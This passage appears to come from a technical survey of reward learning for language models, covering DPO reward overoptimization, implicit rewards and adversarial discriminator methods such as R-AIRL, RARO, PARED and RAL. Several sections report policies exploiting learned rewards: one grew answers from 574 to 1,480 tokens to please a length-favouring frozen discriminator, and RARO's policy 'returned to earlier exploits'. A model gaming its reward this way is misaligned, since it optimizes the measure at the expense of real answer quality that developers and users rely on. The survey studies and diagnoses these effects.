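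Optimizing any learned reward too far can make a policy worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for explicit rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed reward model in place of people. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for DPO and two related methods with other loss functions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated soonest.

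Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no discernible relationship to the quality of the policy. This limits what the accuracy comparisons above can show about training a new policy.

Their explanation is that the comparisons leave too much undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is smallest whenever A and B are equally likely, so the policies (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) have the same loss. With $\beta = 1$, the second policy gives C, which nobody has judged, an implicit reward of 1.08, while A and B get −3.51. An explicit reward model can also be wrong about C. But in DPO the policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so lowering the total probability of the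 judged answers raises that of the others. In a small simulated environment with a single comparison, DPO moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

A falling reward for the preferred answers isn't in itself a sign of failure, though. *From r to Q* points out that the average log-ratio over the reference policy's answers is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which is zero at the start of training and negative once the model differs from the reference. Fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred answers makes its samples resemble them, so their implicit reward should fall too. In the summarization experiments, win rates at first improved as this reward fell, and declined only later.

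Some recent papers use the word "disentangled" in connection with this fall. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls training disentangled if it makes the rejected answer less likely without also making the preferred one less likely. Because DPO gives the two log-probabilities equal weight, both fall if their gradients are similar and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. The paper proposes rebalancing the weights during training. Disentanglement in this sense is a property of the training process, and it does not ensure that the learned reward is disentangled in Fu and colleagues' sense.

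### A reward in every language model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) are much more optimistic. In *Generalist Reward Models*, they claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a good reward model, even without preference data. They interpret the model's logits, the numbers that a softmax turns into token probabilities, as soft Q-values. As in IQ-Learn, the reward of a token is then $Q(s,a) - V(s')$. They report that this reward outperforms methods that ask a language model to judge answers, and can surpass reward models trained on human preferences.

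A short calculation shows what the formula measures. At temperature 1, with no discounting and no value after the end of the answer, the rewards of an answer's tokens add up to

$$\sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] = V(x) + \sum_t \log\pi(a_t|s_t) = V(x) + \log\pi(y|x).$$

For two answers to the same prompt, the difference in total reward is the difference in log-likelihood. How that reward is divided among tokens is arbitrary, because adding a constant to all the next-token logits after a given text changes no probability but shifts reward from one token to the next. *From r to Q* identifies this free constant with the shaping potential.

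The claim that a useful reward is latent in a language model means that likely answers tend to be good. That is plausible for a model fine-tuned on careful answers, but less so for one trained on web text, where a common misconception can be more likely than the truth. Using log-probability as the reward also matches the maximum-entropy IRL solution $r = \log\pi_E$, with the people who wrote the training text as the experts.

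Li and colleagues also claim to prove that RL on this reward improves on the original model, making its error grow linearly rather than quadratically with answer length. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, however, the optimal policy for the reward $\log\pi$ is $\pi$ itself. Any improvement must therefore come from a smaller bonus, which concentrates the policy on the answers to which the model already assigns the highest probability.

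## Discriminator rewards in language-model training

DPO computes its reward from the language model's own probabilities. Developers can also train a language model with a separate discriminator that compares its answers with an expert's, as GAIL does for robots. *TextGAIL* (Wu et al., 2021) did this with smaller models. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) trained a discriminator to distinguish a model's answers before fine-tuning from its answers afterward. It used the discriminator only to pick the best of several answers and left adversarial training to future work. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier et al., 2024) studied IRL as an alternative to maximum likelihood.

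Several methods from 2025 and 2026 alternate between updating a discriminator and training a language model with the discriminator's output as the reward. Some take their name or reward formula from AIRL, but their discriminator logits do not necessarily include the policy's log-probability.

### What goes into the discriminator

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, which learns from worked solutions. Its discriminator is a language model with a new output layer that produces one logit per token. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, which needs only final answers. A critic receives an expert's answer and the policy's, generates reasoning about them in text, and then either picks one as the expert's or outputs a tie. The critic and the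 policy are the same language model with different prompts.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, which reduces each answer to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has only 44 weights and a constant. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) presents reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), in which a language-model judge outputs a single token, whose probability is $D$.

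| | Demonstrations | Input to the discriminator | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | worked solutions | the solution up to each token | $\log D - \log(1-D)$, averaged over tokens |
| RARO | final answers | the expert's answer and the policy's | 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer, 0.6 for a tie, otherwise 0 |
| PARED | complete answers | eight features of the answer | $\log D$ |
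| RAL | final answers | the prompt and the answer | $D$ |

None of these discriminators subtracts $\log\pi$. R-AIRL uses AIRL's reward formula, but its logit is the plain output of the network, as in GAIL. (The loss that Fanconi and colleagues print has the wrong sign on its first term. Minimizing it would teach the discriminator to reject the positive examples too.)

*Your Reward Function for RL Is Your Best PRM for Search* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called AIRL-S. According to Bou and colleagues, AIRL-S trains an adversarial reward for reasoning steps on solutions that have passed a correctness check, and combines it with a binary reward for the final answer. The title refers to reusing this process reward model (PRM) to guide a search for better answers. Neither Bou and colleagues' description nor the method's name shows whether the discriminator's logit includes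 $\log\pi$.

### Why the log-probability is missing

In several of these methods, the required log-probability isn't available. AIRL's structure needs the policy's density over whatever the discriminator classifies. In RARO and RAL, the policy writes out its reasoning $z$ before the answer $y$, but the discriminator receives only the answer. The probability of that answer is

$$\pi(y|x) = \sum_z \pi(z,y|x),$$

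a sum over every possible chain of reasoning. Cai and colleagues point out that this sum makes maximum-likelihood training impractical, and it would be just as much of an obstacle to a structured discriminator. PARED would need the density of a feature vector, which is a sum over all the answers with those features. So a language model that reasons before answering no longer has the computable density that Finn and colleagues' discriminator relies on. R-AIRL could include the term, because its discriminator reads the whole text that the policy generated.

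RARO's derivation starts from maximum likelihood and the closed-form policy that DPO also uses, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, which is optimal for the current reward $r$. The gradient raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of answers sampled from that policy. Cai and colleagues instead sample from the policy they are training, which introduces the same bias as in Kim and Bengio's method. Correcting this bias with importance weights would again require $\pi(y|x)$.

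Even when the log-probability is available, its size is a problem. If a solution has 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, the total is −250. An AIRL discriminator for whole solutions would need an $f$ close to −250 to give this one $D = 0.5$. A 1% error in $f$ would change the logit by 2.5, enough to move $D$ from 0.5 to 0.92. The policy's reward would have the same error, and differences in length could easily outweigh differences in quality. Fu and colleagues' GAN-GCL subtracted log-probabilities summed over whole robot trajectories and learned poorly.

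A baseline from Cai and colleagues gives indirect evidence of this problem. It rewards the policy for reasoning that makes the expert's answer more likely, as measured by the answer's log-probability. To keep the rewards from vanishing or exploding, they multiplied the log-probability by 0.1 and clipped the result at a minimum of −1. A 100-token answer reaches this minimum if each token has probability 0.9.

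The large magnitude of a full response's log-probability doesn't alone rule out including the term in a discriminator. A discriminator that classifies single tokens, as R-AIRL's does, would subtract only a few units at a time. SPIN subtracts one language model's log-probability from another's, so most of the magnitude cancels.

Another argument for leaving out $\log\pi$ is that all four methods already use a KL penalty, which puts $-\beta\log\pi$ into the policy's objective, though with a much smaller weight than in AIRL. Doubling an answer's probability between discriminator updates lowers AIRL's reward for it by 0.69, but with RARO's $\beta$ of 0.001, the KL penalty subtracts only 0.0007. The penalty limits drift from the reference policy over the whole of training, but it hardly makes up for an outdated discriminator.

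With an ideal discriminator, leaving out the term makes no difference to the policy, because the logit is the same log-ratio either way.

The published ablations of these methods do not test including a $\log\pi$ term in the logit. Fanconi and colleagues varied the labels, the corrupted examples, the limits on the reward and the number of samples per prompt. Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, the pairwise comparison, the tie option, the stored examples and the shared model, one at a time. The most direct evidence of the term's effect is still Orsini and colleagues' finding that subtracting $\log\pi$ hurt imitation in simulated robots, mainly with an off-policy algorithm. R-AIRL would be a natural method for repeating that test on text.

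### Rewarding the probability instead of the logit

RAL's reward is $D$ itself, which Bou and colleagues chose because it was more stable in practice. They also cite an argument from VARL, a method by Damani and colleagues (2026) that multiplies a discriminator's output by the result of a correctness check. The logit has no upper or lower limit, so a few extreme values can dominate a gradient estimate, while $D$ always lies between 0 and 1. With an optimal discriminator, its average over the policy's answers is

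$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[D^*(y)] = \sum_y \frac{p(y)\,\pi(y)}{p(y)+\pi(y)} = \frac12 - \frac14\sum_y\frac{(p(y)-\pi(y))^2}{p(y)+\pi(y)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of reference answers. The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, so a higher average reward means a closer match. The average can never exceed 1/2.

However, an actual policy update holds the judge fixed, so it follows the gradient of $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12\pi)$, one of the two terms that make up the Jensen–Shannon divergence, rather than the gradient of this divergence. Differentiating the middle expression with respect to $\pi(y)$ gives $D^*(y)^2$, whereas holding the judge fixed gives $D^*(y)$. Both objectives have their optimum at $\pi = p$, so the difference affects only the path of training.

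### Comparisons with fine-tuning and verifiers

Language models usually learn from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, their version of behavioural cloning. For tasks with checkable answers, developers can also use a verifier, a program that rewards correct answers. The table compares both methods with discriminator rewards. Its figures are percentages correct and are comparable only within a row.

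| Method and task | Fine-tuning | Discriminator | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL, school mathematics (GSM8K), Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| R-AIRL, mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro), Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| RARO, reaching 24 with four numbers | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| RARO, harder mathematics (DeepMath), 7B model | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| RAL, multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
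| RAL, arithmetic puzzles in code | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| RAL, chemical formulas from molecular structures | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, but this counts the best of three versions for each combination. The versions apply the discriminator to the last token, every 15th token or all tokens. Scoring only the last token usually worked best. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% this way and 38.4% when every token was scored. One reason may be that R-AIRL averages the scores and gives every token in a solution the same credit, so the extra scores add noise without giving good steps more credit than bad ones.

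R-AIRL also depends heavily on checking answers, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as needing no verifier. They count a policy's solution as a positive example if its final answer matches the expert's, and as a negative one otherwise. In school mathematics, a verifier likewise compares an answer with a correct one. When they instead labelled solutions only by whether the expert or the policy wrote them, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model was 31%, compared with 56% using the answer check. GAIL and AIRL use these simpler labels, so the ablation suggests that the original adversarial method didn't learn much about correct reasoning here. A real verifier did better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations.

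RAL uses no such check, and its judge scores new answers without access to the correct ones, which makes its results more surprising. Bou and colleagues found that the judge gave higher scores to wrong answers that were numerically closer, especially when the judge was large. This may also explain why RAL outperformed the verifier on chemical formulas. When all of the policy's attempts at a problem are wrong, a verifier provides no learning signal, but a judge can still rank them. The comparison isn't entirely even, because RAL trained for longer than the verifier runs and its best judges were often much larger than the policy. Fine-tuning did better than both on the chemical task.

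The large gains over fine-tuning in RARO and RAL come partly from letting the model reason before it answers. The reference answers contain no worked steps, so the fine-tuned model learns to state the product of two four-digit numbers immediately, while the policy trained with RL can calculate first. Cai and colleagues' comparison with DPO has the same problem, so it doesn't show that a separate discriminator is better than a log-ratio of two policies. Their DPO baseline starts from the fine-tuned model and is trained to prefer the expert's answer to one from the model, much as in SPIN. It scored 40.4% on the number puzzle and 36.9% on DeepMath, well below RARO.

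PARED is a closer comparison because its tasks are ordinary conversations. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and another language model judged the results. When PARED started from a fine-tuned Qwen model, its answers beat those of the original Qwen model 85.8% of the time, compared with 82.0% for DPO and 79.0% for fine-tuning alone, though the 95% intervals for PARED and DPO overlap. Without the fine-tuning stage, PARED reached 72.1%, about the same as RL on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. With a Gemma model, RL on that average did better than PARED, at 75.9% against 61.8%. Learning the feature weights therefore sometimes helps, but much of the gain may come from the features themselves.

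Open-ended writing has no verifier to compare with. With GPT-5 as the judge, Cai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model won 25.0% of comparisons with published poems, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts of grant proposals from their titles. Biomedical researchers shown a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Five language models made the same mistake 35% of the time, but at most 4% of the time for any of the baselines.

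### When the policy approaches the data

A discriminator without $\log\pi$ in its logit, such as GAIL's, gives the same output for every input once the policy matches the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues list this weakening of the reward signal as one of PARED's limitations. On multiplication, the accuracy of RAL's judge fell towards 50% as the policy improved.

A flat discriminator can also be noisy. Cai and colleagues first tried a critic that classifies one answer at a time as the expert's or the policy's. When the policy is as good as the expert, this critic can only guess, so the policy receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random. RARO's critic compares two answers and can declare a tie. On the mathematical tasks, it receives 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy then receives a constant 0.6,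 which removes the noise but is no more informative than a random reward. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie in around 70% of cases. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the tie option lowered accuracy on DeepMath from 41.3% to 38.6%, and removing the pairwise comparison lowered it to 36.9%. Neither drop is conclusive, because the standard deviations are 1.9 points.

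Training on old examples preserves some of the signal. RARO's critic takes half of its training pairs from all earlier rounds. Without them, the policy returned to earlier exploits that the critic no longer detected, and training eventually collapsed. PARED gives half of the weight to its initial data, so half of its negative examples always come from the starting policy. For example, suppose again that three possible outcomes have probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in the demonstrations and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) under the starting policy. When the trained policy matches the demonstrations, the negative examples average (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the ideal logits are 0.41, 0 and −1.10 instead of all being zero.

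But a reward that isn't flat at the demonstrations pushes the policy past them. In this example, with no KL penalty, training settles only at (0.8, 0.2, 0), where the first two outcomes have equal rewards and the third has a lower one. Something similar may have happened in the PARED runs that started from a fine-tuned model, where the policy's features moved further from those of the demonstrations even though its answers improved. The restricted discriminator could also explain this, since it compares only averages of the features, their squares and their products.

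### Reusing the learned reward

In most tests of reuse, the discriminator chooses among finished answers. Using R-AIRL's reward to choose one of 16 solutions beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 percentage points. The largest gain was for the Qwen model that scored 38.4%, which had a lot of room to improve. Fanconi and colleagues also used rewards from two other models, trained on each of the three datasets, to choose among a fine-tuned Qwen model's solutions. All 18 combinations of reward and test dataset beat a random choice, which is good evidence that the rewards capture something general about correct solutions.

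The token scores can also locate errors. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted one wrong number or operator into a correct solution, a Llama model's reward fell most steeply within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, against 12% by chance. However, the discriminator had been trained on the same kinds of artificial error, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

RARO's critic can run a knockout tournament among the policy's answers. A tournament among 16 answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. PARED's gain from choosing among 16 answers was smaller, with its choice beating a random alternative 58.2% of the time. Its discriminator was good at distinguishing GPT-5.1's answers from those of the model it was ranking, but this is evidently easier than ranking a single model's answers. Bou and colleagues treat the judge as part of training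 and note that developers can discard it afterwards.

AIRL's transfer test is more demanding because a new policy can learn to exploit errors in the reward. In the closest experiment, Wiliński and colleagues trained PARED's discriminator against the initial policy and then froze it. Its weights favoured long answers. The policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the discriminator came to rate the policy's answers above the expert's in most cases. The win rate was 58.1%, compared with 85.8% when they kept updating the discriminator. After they removed length from the features, the frozen version reached 83.7% and the updated one 84.6%. A frozen reward can therefore work if its inputs leave few ways to exploit it.

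A discriminator from the end of training might fail differently, because it rewards only what still distinguishes the policy from the expert. If the policy learned early on to be polite and later to be accurate, the final discriminator might reward only accuracy, and a new policy trained on it could stay rude. Bou and colleagues see this shift in what is rewarded as an advantage during training, because it directs the policy from superficial features to deeper ones. Cai and colleagues report that their critic may score very different answers highest at different stages.

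Keeping $\log\pi$ would in theory prevent this loss, since AIRL's $f$ converges to the expert's log-probabilities and not to zero. For text, though, this may help little, because a fine-tuned model already estimates those log-probabilities and restricting the reward to states doesn't make them more useful. Fanconi and colleagues compared R-AIRL's reward with log-probability as scores for solutions from fine-tuned models. With only a few solutions to choose from, selecting by the reward gave a correct one more often than selecting by log-probability.
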